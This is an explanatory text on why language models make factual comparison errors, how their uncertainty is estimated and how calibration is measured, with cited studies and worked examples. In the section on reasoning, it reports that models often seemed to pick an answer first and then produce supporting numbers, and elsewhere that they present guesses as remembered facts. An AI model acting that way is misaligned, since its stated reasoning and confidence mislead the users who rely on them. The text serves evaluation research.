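It is hard to tell from ordinary questions why a model makes a particular choice. Mount Everest is the highest mountain, but it is also the most famous, and its name often appears near the word "highest". A model could choose it for any of these reasons.

Lehmann and colleagues separated the possible reasons by recording four yes-or-no features for each comparison:

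- Fame: is the thing with the higher value also the more popular one?
- Order: does the thing with the higher value come first in the question?
- Word association: is its name more closely associated with words such as "longest" than the other name is? The researchers measured this with word vectors, which reflect how often words appear together.
- Knowledge: do the model's own values put the two things in the right order?

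The four features make 16 combinations, and the researchers drew the same number of comparisons from each. As a result, each feature, including fame, pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, whatever the other features were. This meant discarding a lot of data. For Qwen3-32B, only 90 of 4,704 country comparisons remained, so results for single attributes can be much less certain than the overall results.

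They measured the effect of each feature with a risk ratio:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{\text{accuracy when the feature is present}}{\text{accuracy when it is absent}}$$

If a model is right 60% of the time when the longer river comes first and 30% when it comes second, the risk ratio for order is 2. A ratio of 1 means the feature made no difference. For order, Lehmann and colleagues inverted any ratio below 1, so the figure measures how strongly a model favors one position but not which one.

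| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order | Nearly 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest Qwen3 model; higher than fame and word association for every model |
| Fame | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Knowledge | Up to about 1.5 for the largest models |

For most of the small and mid-sized models, the order of the names affected accuracy more than the model's knowledge did. Models also tended to be less accurate when the question asked for the smaller of two things rather than the larger. This difference was smaller in larger models and negligible for Qwen3-32B.

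Lehmann and colleagues point out that risk ratios are a poor way to compare models. A feature that raises accuracy by 10 points has a ratio of 1.25 if accuracy starts at 40%, but only about 1.13 if it starts at 80%. The rise in the knowledge ratio with model size is therefore only weak evidence that larger models rely more on what they know.

A second analysis gives better evidence. The researchers trained a simple statistical predictor of each model's choices, using fame, word association and the model's preference for a position. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own values did, but the values were more accurate for the larger models.

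### Why larger models choose better

Greater knowledge explains only part of why larger models choose better. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much bigger models, yet did worse on comparisons. The result for Llama3-8B is doubtful because the model gave no usable number in 11% of cases on average, and in 48% for one attribute. Lehmann and colleagues removed those cases, and if the removed cases mostly involved obscure things, the remaining ones were easier. Mistral-7B is the better example because it almost always gave a number.

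Lehmann and colleagues then looked at comparisons in which a model's numerical values implied one answer and the statistical predictor gave the other. The larger models tended to follow their values when these were a reliable basis for the ranking. If a model gives lengths of 310 km and 90 km for two rivers, even large errors are unlikely to change the ranking, but with values of 240 km and 235 km, a small error could reverse it. The researchers compared the gap between the two values (on a logarithmic scale) in cases where the model followed its values and cases where it followed the predictor. The gap was larger when the model followed its values, by an average of 0.04 standard deviations for the 1-billion-parameter models and 0.79 for the 32-billion ones. The larger models were also more likely to follow values that were accurate and that stayed the same when the question was reworded.

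Part of larger models' advantage comes from using their knowledge when it is reliable. The smallest models followed the shortcuts about as often when their values for the two items were far apart as when they were close. This analysis is descriptive, because the researchers did not change what a model knew to see whether its choices changed.

### Is the shortcut sensible?

A model is arguably right to use a shortcut when it hardly knows the values. If someone has only a vague idea of the lengths of two rivers, it makes sense to guess that the more famous one is longer. Psychologists have defended people's use of this recognition heuristic on these grounds, and *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) cites evidence that people with higher cognitive ability use it more when it works and less when it doesn't. The larger models showed a similar pattern.

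How well popularity predicts the answer to a comparison question depends on the attribute. In the pairs that Lehmann and colleagues used, the more popular item had the higher value 68% of the time for countries and 61% for rivers. A model whose values put obscure rivers in the right order only 55% of the time would be right more often if it chose the more popular river. For buildings the figure was 50%, no better than chance. For chemical elements, the more popular one had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the best known.

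The defence fails completely for order, which was the strongest shortcut, because a name's position contains no information about the answer when a test presents every pair in both orders.

The results for the Qwen3 models also suggest that they used shortcuts too often. When these models followed shortcuts that contradicted their own values, they were right less than half the time. Because each question had only two possible answers, they would have been right more often by following their values.

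Even a sensible guess is a problem for the user if the model presents it like a remembered fact. Comparing the model's choice with the values it gave at least shows that its answers are inconsistent.

### Why reasoning helps only a little

The obvious remedy is to have the model write down both values before it chooses. Lehmann and colleagues tried this with the three Qwen3 models by letting them reason for up to 1,024 tokens. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, and internal consistency rose by almost as much, but the models still often contradicted their separately stated values.

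The researchers read a sample of the reasoning and found several causes. The models often seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers that supported it. Some replies skipped the reasoning or relied on rough arguments instead of numbers, and some ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

In other cases the model gave different numbers while reasoning than when asked for each value separately. Asked separately, Qwen3-32B gave heights of 2,160 m for Mount Davis and 1,686 m for Grand Colombier. When it reasoned about which was lower, it gave 1,482 m and 1,547 m and chose Mount Davis. The choice was correct, since the real heights are 979 m and 1,534 m, but it counted as inconsistent because it disagreed with the heights given separately. Internal consistency therefore understates how often a model follows the numbers in its own reasoning. Testers can measure this by also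 comparing the final choice with the numbers in the same reply.

The average gain from reasoning was small, but the way the models chose changed more. On the balanced set of comparisons, reasoning nearly eliminated the effects of fame, order and word association for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, while order remained decisive for Qwen3-1.7B. Reasoning can therefore remove most of these shortcuts' influence, but errors in the numbers the model recalls can still lead to a wrong choice.

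### Contradictions in frontier models

Lehmann and colleagues found that the order of the items in a comparison question often affects a model's answer more than its knowledge does, but they tested only fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, contradict themselves less often, although the evidence for this comes from different tests.

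Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 leading models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". There were 4,834 pairs, and the models reasoned before answering. A model that answers "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, has contradicted itself. The researchers drew ten replies to each question and counted a pair only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the error matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The rates below therefore cover only strong, systematic contradictions:

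| Model | Pairs with systematic contradictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

The models often supported their answers with different facts in the two replies, such as different release dates for the same film. In other cases, the argument changed. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" and gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered "no" in 126 of 200 replies. In one of these, the reason given was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

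The best models' low contradiction rates are encouraging, but Arcuschin and colleagues had removed obscure things from the test. A model that knows both values well has little need for a shortcut, so contradictions may be more common among rare facts. Testers should therefore report internal consistency separately for each frequency band.

Studies of order in other kinds of questions fit this explanation. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options in a law school admission test. This made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were right about 98% of the time. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked for preferences, so its questions had no correct answer. Swapping the two options reversed 18.8% of GPT-5.6-Terra's clear choices and 46.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Frontier models can therefore still be sensitive to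 order, at least when no known fact settles the answer. Neither study tested recall of rare facts, so testers should keep swapping the names even for the newest models.

### Known facts that frontier models fail to apply

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, provide the most direct evidence that frontier models can fail to use facts they seem to have learned. Scientist QA, the closed-book part of their TrapQA test, has 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules out one of them, and the model must choose between the two. Like comparisons of size, these questions require the model to recall facts about two things and combine them.

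In one question, the model must choose whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten fits the description of a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. A model that answers both correctly has the information needed to choose between them.

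They tested four models, each with less and more reasoning, which makes eight configurations:

| Model and setting | Wrong choices, all questions | Questions with both separate facts right | Wrong choices among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
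| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% |

More reasoning greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek, but helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and Gemini not at all. The ranking of the models is less reliable than the general pattern, because Gemini wrote the questions and may have had an advantage on them.

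When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models therefore had little trouble understanding the questions when the prompt supplied the facts.

Fame doesn't explain the errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every configuration made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% on those questions and 13.5% on the rest. Lehmann and colleagues found a different effect of fame, but they used a different task. Fame is a clue to a river's length, but not to whether a scientist fits a given description. Models probably also know more about famous scientists, which makes them easier to rule out.

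Hu and colleagues conclude that many errors come from failing to apply known facts. The last column of the table supports this less strongly than it appears to, because a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning answered exactly one of the two separate questions correctly in 362 cases. If it knew one fact in each of these cases and guessed the other at even odds, it would also have guessed correctly in about 362 other cases, which would be counted as knowing both facts. It chose the wrong scientist in 37% of the first 362 cases. At the same rate, the cases with lucky guesses would account for about 133 of the 159 errors it made despite answering both separate questions correctly.

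That is an extreme assumption, and it doesn't explain the results for every model. The same calculation for Gemini with low reasoning accounts for only about 16 of 57 such errors. So frontier models probably sometimes fail to apply facts they know, but these figures aren't enough to tell how often. A tester could get a better estimate by asking each separate question several times in different wordings, and counting a fact as known only if the model answers correctly every time.

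## Obtaining an uncertainty estimate and testing it

Someone who asks a model a single question usually wants to know how far to trust the answer. A contradiction shows only that the model has made a mistake somewhere, but an uncertainty estimate should help. A tester can get one from the model's token probabilities, its repeated answers to the same question, its statements about its own answer, or its internal state. These sources measure different things, and none is useful until the tester has checked it against graded answers.

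### The probability of the answer

The most direct estimate is the probability the model gave to its own answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. For "1931" in the earlier example, this was 0.98 × 0.12, or about 0.12. Token probabilities are always available for open-weight models, but commercial services may withhold them.

Strictly, this number measures how likely the model was to write exactly those words. Every extra token lowers it, so a long answer looks more doubtful than a short one with the same content. The length-normalised version corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the $L$ token probabilities:

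$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\right)^{1/L}$$

Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by this mean.

However, normalising can hide the model's uncertainty. For "1931" alone, the mean is 0.34. If the model instead writes a full sentence with six more tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the product falls to 0.09 and the mean rises to 0.74, although the year is no more probable. A tester can largely avoid both problems by asking for the year alone.

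Neither version accounts for different wordings of the same answer. A model that always places a composer's birth in Florence might divide its probability among "Florence", "Florence, Italy" and "He was born in Florence", and each would look doubtful. For these reasons, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) warn in *U-Space* against treating the probability of a sequence as the reliability of an answer.

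### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

A tester can avoid the wording problem by asking the same question several times and comparing what the answers mean. The software has to sample tokens, because greedy decoding would produce the same answer each time. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. The tester needs only the model's text to calculate it, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

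Agreement ignores how the remaining answers are spread. Semantic entropy takes this into account. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Draw ten answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. A language model judges whether one answer implies another, given the question, and then whether the reverse holds. If both do, the two answers belong in the same group.
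3. Compute the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

In the simpler, discrete version, $p_c$ is the share of the ten answers in group $c$. Suppose six answers give 1928 as the year Jonas Ebbrell died, three give 1940 and one gives 1931. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Zero means that all ten answers agree.

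| How ten answers divide by meaning | Agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| Ten different meanings | 10% | 2.30 |

The full version weights each group by the length-normalised probabilities of its answers, so it needs token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well.

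The grouping step can wrongly separate compatible answers. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups, so the entropy was high. Asking "in what year" would have prevented this. Semantic entropy also does not detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

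### The model's own judgement

Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In the version Farquhar and colleagues tested, known as P(True), the model first produces several answers. It then receives the list, followed by its most likely answer, and must classify that answer as (a) true or (b) false. The estimate is the probability it gives to the token "a". The prompt can include up to 20 solved examples, each with a proposed answer and the correct verdict. P(True) requires access to token probabilities, as well as reference answers for any solved examples.

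Users of a chat service can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, but the percentage is generated text. A model can write "90%" because people often write it after confident statements, regardless of the probabilities it gave to the alternative answers.

Hedging words such as "probably" and "I think" are a coarser form of the same estimate. A tester could still use them if each word corresponded to a stable level of confidence, even an unusual one. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. For each sentence a model wrote, Liu and Cohan sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these shares over all sentences with a given hedging word to get that word's confidence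 level on each dataset.

The levels were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so if "probably" went with a confidence of 0.7 on one dataset, it might easily go with 0.45 or 0.95 on another. GPT-5's hedges also tended to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate (a correlation of 0.63), so a reader can't interpret "probably" without knowing how hard the questions are.

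The ranking of the words looked more stable across datasets, but for Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of any hedge as one of the "words". Without it, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, with almost no change. The study compares hedges with agreement among samples, so even a perfectly consistent hedge would not guarantee that the answer was as likely to be right as the word suggested.

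### Classifiers on internal activations

As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A tester who has access to them can train a classifier to predict whether an answer is correct. The usual choice is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at the last token, $\sigma$ is the same sigmoid as before, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are fitted to answers that someone has already graded. Suslov's classifier also used activations, but it predicted whether the model had seen a fact before instead of whether an answer was correct.

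The choice of token affects the result. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) used uncertainty scores for individual tokens to decide which activations to combine. Classifiers that combined activations from the most uncertain tokens predicted correctness better than the uncertainty scores alone.

A trained classifier may learn features of its training questions that don't carry over to others. Farquhar and colleagues found that their classifier did worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Braun and colleagues build an uncertainty score without graded answers. They take words that express doubt and words that express certainty, find the direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups, and measure how far the activations point towards doubt. They combine this with the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.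 On four reasoning benchmarks, their score carried over to new tasks more reliably than trained classifiers did. Pushing the activations towards doubt also made models hesitate on simple questions, which is evidence that the direction affects behaviour. It is still unclear whether the method works as well for rare facts.

| Estimate | What it is uncertainty about | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | The exact words of the answer | Token probabilities |
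| Length-normalised probability | The average token in the answer | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among samples | Whether the model would give the same answer again | Text of several answers |
| Semantic entropy | How widely the meanings of the answers vary | Text of several answers; token probabilities for the full version |
| P(True) | Whether the model would classify the answer as true | Token probabilities |
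| Stated percentage or hedging word | What the model would write about its confidence | Text of one answer |
| Classifier on activations | Whether the answer resembles earlier correct ones | Activations and graded answers |

### Ambiguous questions and disputed facts

High semantic entropy means that a model's answers vary, which can happen because the model lacks knowledge or because the question has several readings. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a question about the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust. The answer is granite for the continents and mafic rocks, such as basalt, for the ocean floor, so a model that alternates between the two may know both facts. They tested six uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, and all predicted errors better on unambiguous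 questions. The problem affects ordinary tests too, since about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are underspecified.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates the causes by using three versions of each of 539 questions. One version has a single correct answer. Another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The last omits a detail, so the right response is to ask what the user means. The score is the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves when the tester discards the most uncertain answers. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding in the best possible order. These are averages over five models:

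| Estimate | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Mix of single-answer and underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Stated confidence was the best of these three on questions with one correct answer and by far the worst on questions with several. The uncertainty estimates were too high when a question had several valid answers, because the models spread their probability among those answers. Underspecified questions made the estimates too low, because the models often picked one interpretation and answered without any sign of doubt.

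Sources can also disagree about a fact even when the question is clear. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a closed-book test of 1,094 such questions, each with at least two documented answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The researchers looked for contradictory statements in web pages that a standard quality filter would reject, then searched for independent support for each answer, and human reviewers checked the results. They prompted models to give every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed.

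Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of the questions, gave only some of them to 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%. For Mother Teresa, 18 models gave both dates, 13 gave only one, and 1 failed. The replies with both dates typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th.

ElephantBench illustrates two ways to misread semantic entropy, although it doesn't measure it. Suppose six of ten samples give 26 August, three give 27 August and one gives a date in 1911. The entropy is 0.90, the same as for Ebbrell's death, but here nine of the ten answers have a documented source. A tester should therefore look at the groups of answers before treating high entropy as a sign of ignorance. Low entropy doesn't mean that sources agree either, because a model that always answers 26 August without mentioning the other date would have an entropy of zero.

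Fact frequency also matters here, and Pan and colleagues measured it separately for each answer by counting the documents that supported it in a web collection. When the less common answer had more support (by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), the share of complete replies was 15 percentage points higher. When the more common answer had more support, the share of partial replies was 14 points higher and the share of failures was 10 points lower. These are correlations, and the collection is only a proxy for the models' training data.

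A partial reply isn't always a fault. One question asks how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading, and the documented answers are 78 and 80, which Pan and colleagues describe as a corrected vote count. No model gave both numbers, but a reply that gives only the corrected one is still useful to the user.

### Measuring calibration

Once each answer has a confidence and a grade, the tester can use a reliability diagram to check whether confidence matches accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the model is overconfident.

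Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the diagram in one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are correct, and 50 at 60%, of which 30 are correct. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the ECE is 5 points, or 0.05. With few answers in a bin, the gap may be mostly due to chance. Some testers therefore choose bin boundaries so that every bin has the same number of answers, and call the result adaptive calibration error.

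An overall ECE can hide large errors that cancel out. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions about common facts and 100 about rare ones, always with a confidence of 0.8:

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 common facts | 80% | 95 | 15 points underconfident |
| 100 rare facts | 80% | 65 | 15 points overconfident |
| All 200 | 80% | 160 | 0 |

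All the answers fall into one bin, where accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is zero. Yet the confidence is wrong by 15 points for every question. The gap on rare facts is too large to be due to chance, since 65 correct out of 100 has a margin of error of about 9 points. Testers should therefore compute calibration separately for each frequency band.

Real models can show the same flat confidence. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) grouped answers to multiple-choice questions by the popularity of the option the model chose. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, while accuracy fell from 45% when models chose obscure names to 3% when they chose popular ones. This happened because the models tended to choose famous options even when they were wrong. The grouping differs from frequency bands, which depend on the fact rather than the model's choice.

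ECE also rewards uninformative estimates. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can get a perfect ECE by always stating its overall accuracy. The Brier score is harder to satisfy:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

Here $c_j$ is the confidence in answer $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A lower Brier score is better. In the example above, it is 0.16. If the model instead gave a confidence of 0.95 for common facts and 0.65 for rare ones, the ECE would still be zero, but the Brier score would fall to 0.14.

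### Measuring how well an estimate ranks answers

Semantic entropy is not a probability, so nobody can say whether 0.90 nats is well calibrated. But a tester can still ask whether wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than correct ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve":

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_i < u_j \mid i \text{ correct},\ j \text{ incorrect})$$

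The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty $u$ than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose three correct answers have entropies of 0, 0.33 and 0.90, and two incorrect ones have 0.67 and 1.23. The correct answer has the lower entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

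Farquhar and colleagues compared methods this way on five datasets with six models. The average AUROC was 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for the classifier on activations. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, also scored 0.69. The models date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the order may differ for current models. The averages also include one dataset of mathematical word problems.

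AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so estimates can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 99% confidence in every correct answer and 95% in every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is 97%, which is 47 points above its accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a milder version of this in several open-weight models, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but was too extreme.

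Better ranking and better calibration don't always go together in training either. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state how likely its answers were to be wrong. One version earned rewards based on the Brier score. The other earned rewards for matching a calibrated estimate based on how much sampled answers varied. They tested both on TriviaQA and Natural Questions:

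| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Before training, with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Trained to match the variation among samples | 0.07 | 0.82 |

Before training, the stated confidence figures were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Of the two trained versions, the one that was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones had more than twice the calibration error of the other. The gap in calibration error was much wider on mathematics problems (0.33 and 0.03), which neither version had trained on.

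Poor calibration is often the easier fault to repair. In Platt scaling, the tester takes a separate set of graded answers and fits the formula

$$p = \sigma(As + B)$$

where $s$ is the original score and $A$ and $B$ are two fitted numbers. The result is a probability, and as long as a higher score means higher confidence both before and after, the ranking stays the same. Temperature scaling is similar but fits only one number. Rescaling can't add information, however. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that the Arabic-English model Jais had a low ECE after temperature scaling, but an AUROC of no more than 0.60. The scaled confidence was close to the model's average accuracy for nearly every question.

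Rescaling would not help in the example with common and rare facts, because every answer has the same score. If the formula also uses each question's frequency band, it can raise the confidence to 0.95 for common facts and lower it to 0.65 for rare ones. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), ordinary rescaling cut the ECE from 0.356 to 0.052. Adding popularity barely changed the ECE but improved the ranking.

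This improvement can be misleading, though. In the example, the corrected confidences raise the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73 only because common facts now rank above rare ones. Within each band, all answers still have the same confidence, so the AUROC is still 0.50. Someone who asks only about obscure engineers would gain nothing from the better ranking. AUROC, like accuracy and ECE, should therefore be reported separately for each band.

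### When the grader favours one method

Both AUROC and ECE depend on which answers the grader marks as correct. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that the choice of grader can change which uncertainty method scores best. They compared 8 methods using 7 automatic graders, 4 models of about 7 billion parameters each, and 4 datasets. Three datasets were closed-book (TriviaQA, SimpleQA and a version of Natural Questions), and the fourth, SQuAD, included a passage with each question.

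The problem arises when the grader and the uncertainty estimate both depend on the length of the answer. One common grader, ROUGE-L, looks for words that appear in the same order in the reply and the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "1931" and the model replies "Tilda Maravec died in 1931". One of the reply's five words matches, so precision is 0.2, and the reply contains the whole reference, so recall is 1. The combined score is

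$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33$$

With the usual pass mark of 0.5, the grader marks this correct reply as wrong. Long replies also score as more uncertain under answer probability. The two errors coincide, so answer probability seems to have predicted a mistake even though the reply was correct.

Santilli and colleagues tested how well the length of a reply works on its own as an uncertainty estimate. Length competed well with real uncertainty methods when the grader compared words or used a simple measure of similarity in meaning, but it came last when a language model did the grading. Four people also rated each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with these ratings best.

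They also proved that random grading errors do less harm than shared ones. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty estimate, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)(a + b - 1)$$

where $a$ is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $b$ is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If both are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every method moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so on average their order stays the same. If the mistakes do depend on something that also affects the estimate, some methods gain and others lose, and a larger test doesn't correct this.

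Reply length is the clearest source of bias shared by the grader and the uncertainty estimate, but not the only one. If the same language model both grades the answers and estimates uncertainty by judging whether they are true, it may make the same errors in both roles. Testers should therefore use a different model as the grader, check a sample of its grades by hand, and report how well reply length alone predicts errors. Asking for short answers also reduces the variation in length that can distort the test.

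### Calibration on factual questions

Most of the evidence so far comes from general question sets. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, measured calibration on BEAR, the test in which a model ranks a list of possible answers. They tested 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters and compared several estimates, including these three:

- Single-wording confidence converts the model's scores for the candidates into probabilities that add up to 1, and takes the highest.
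- The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest.
- The average over rewordings uses five wordings of each fact. It adds up the confidence from the wordings that produced the chosen answer and divides by five, so every wording that disagrees lowers it.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error: single wording | Margin | Average over rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
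| Gemma 3 12B | 54% | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51% | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| OPT-6.7B | 43% | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| BERT (base) | 18% | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.218 |

The figures are adaptive calibration errors. The models were consistently overconfident with a single wording. Averaging their confidence over rewordings gave the best results overall and worked much better than counting how many wordings agreed.

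Part of the benefit of averaging may come from how Kissling and colleagues chose the answer. When the wordings disagreed, they took the answer with the lowest confidence. Suppose three wordings favour Kampala as Uganda's capital at 0.9, and two favour Thimphu at 0.6. The method picks Thimphu, with a confidence of 2 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.24. Low confidence is appropriate for a wrong answer, so calibration looks good, but the user gets the wrong answer even though most wordings favoured the right one. A tester who uses this method should instead keep the answer most wordings agree on and measure calibration again.

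Small models were better calibrated when they had more wrong options to choose from, so calibration errors from tests with different numbers of options aren't comparable. They also don't transfer directly to closed-book recall, where the model has no list of options. Judging a statement's truth from its probability alone is difficult. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), using that probability as the estimate gave an ECE of about 0.29 and an AUROC of about 0.63.

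Kissling and colleagues also inserted hedges into the statements, as in "Balach Marri possibly died in Afghanistan", to see whether the models' probabilities changed. "Possibly" reduced overconfidence more consistently than phrases such as "I'm 0% confident that". But "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in two Gemma 3 chat models, the opposite of what it should do. A tester who adds such words to a prompt should measure their effect instead of relying on their ordinary meaning.

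The available evidence on frontier models is less specific to facts. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 of them to state their confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored the replies with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a model that guessed at random and stated its true chance of being right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, looking up words and things nobody could know, so the results don't show how these models' confidence changes between common and rare facts. To find out, a tester would have to ask for a confidence with each answer in a frequency-banded test and report the ECE and AUROC for each band.

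## Why wrong answers can come with high confidence

When a model doesn't know a fact, it often assigns most of its probability to a single wrong answer. An uncertainty estimate then doesn't warn the user, as it would if the probability were spread thinly over many candidates. One likely reason is that the model substitutes a name that is better known than the right one, or that writers often mention together with the subject.

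### How a familiar name can take over

In the earlier example, 60 documents mention both the film *The Salt Ledger* and Oda Brennick, but only 25 name her as its director. Suppose the film's producer, Marten Hale, is famous and appears with the film in 150 documents. A model asked for the director then has a strong general association between the film and Hale, but only a weak link to Brennick as the director.

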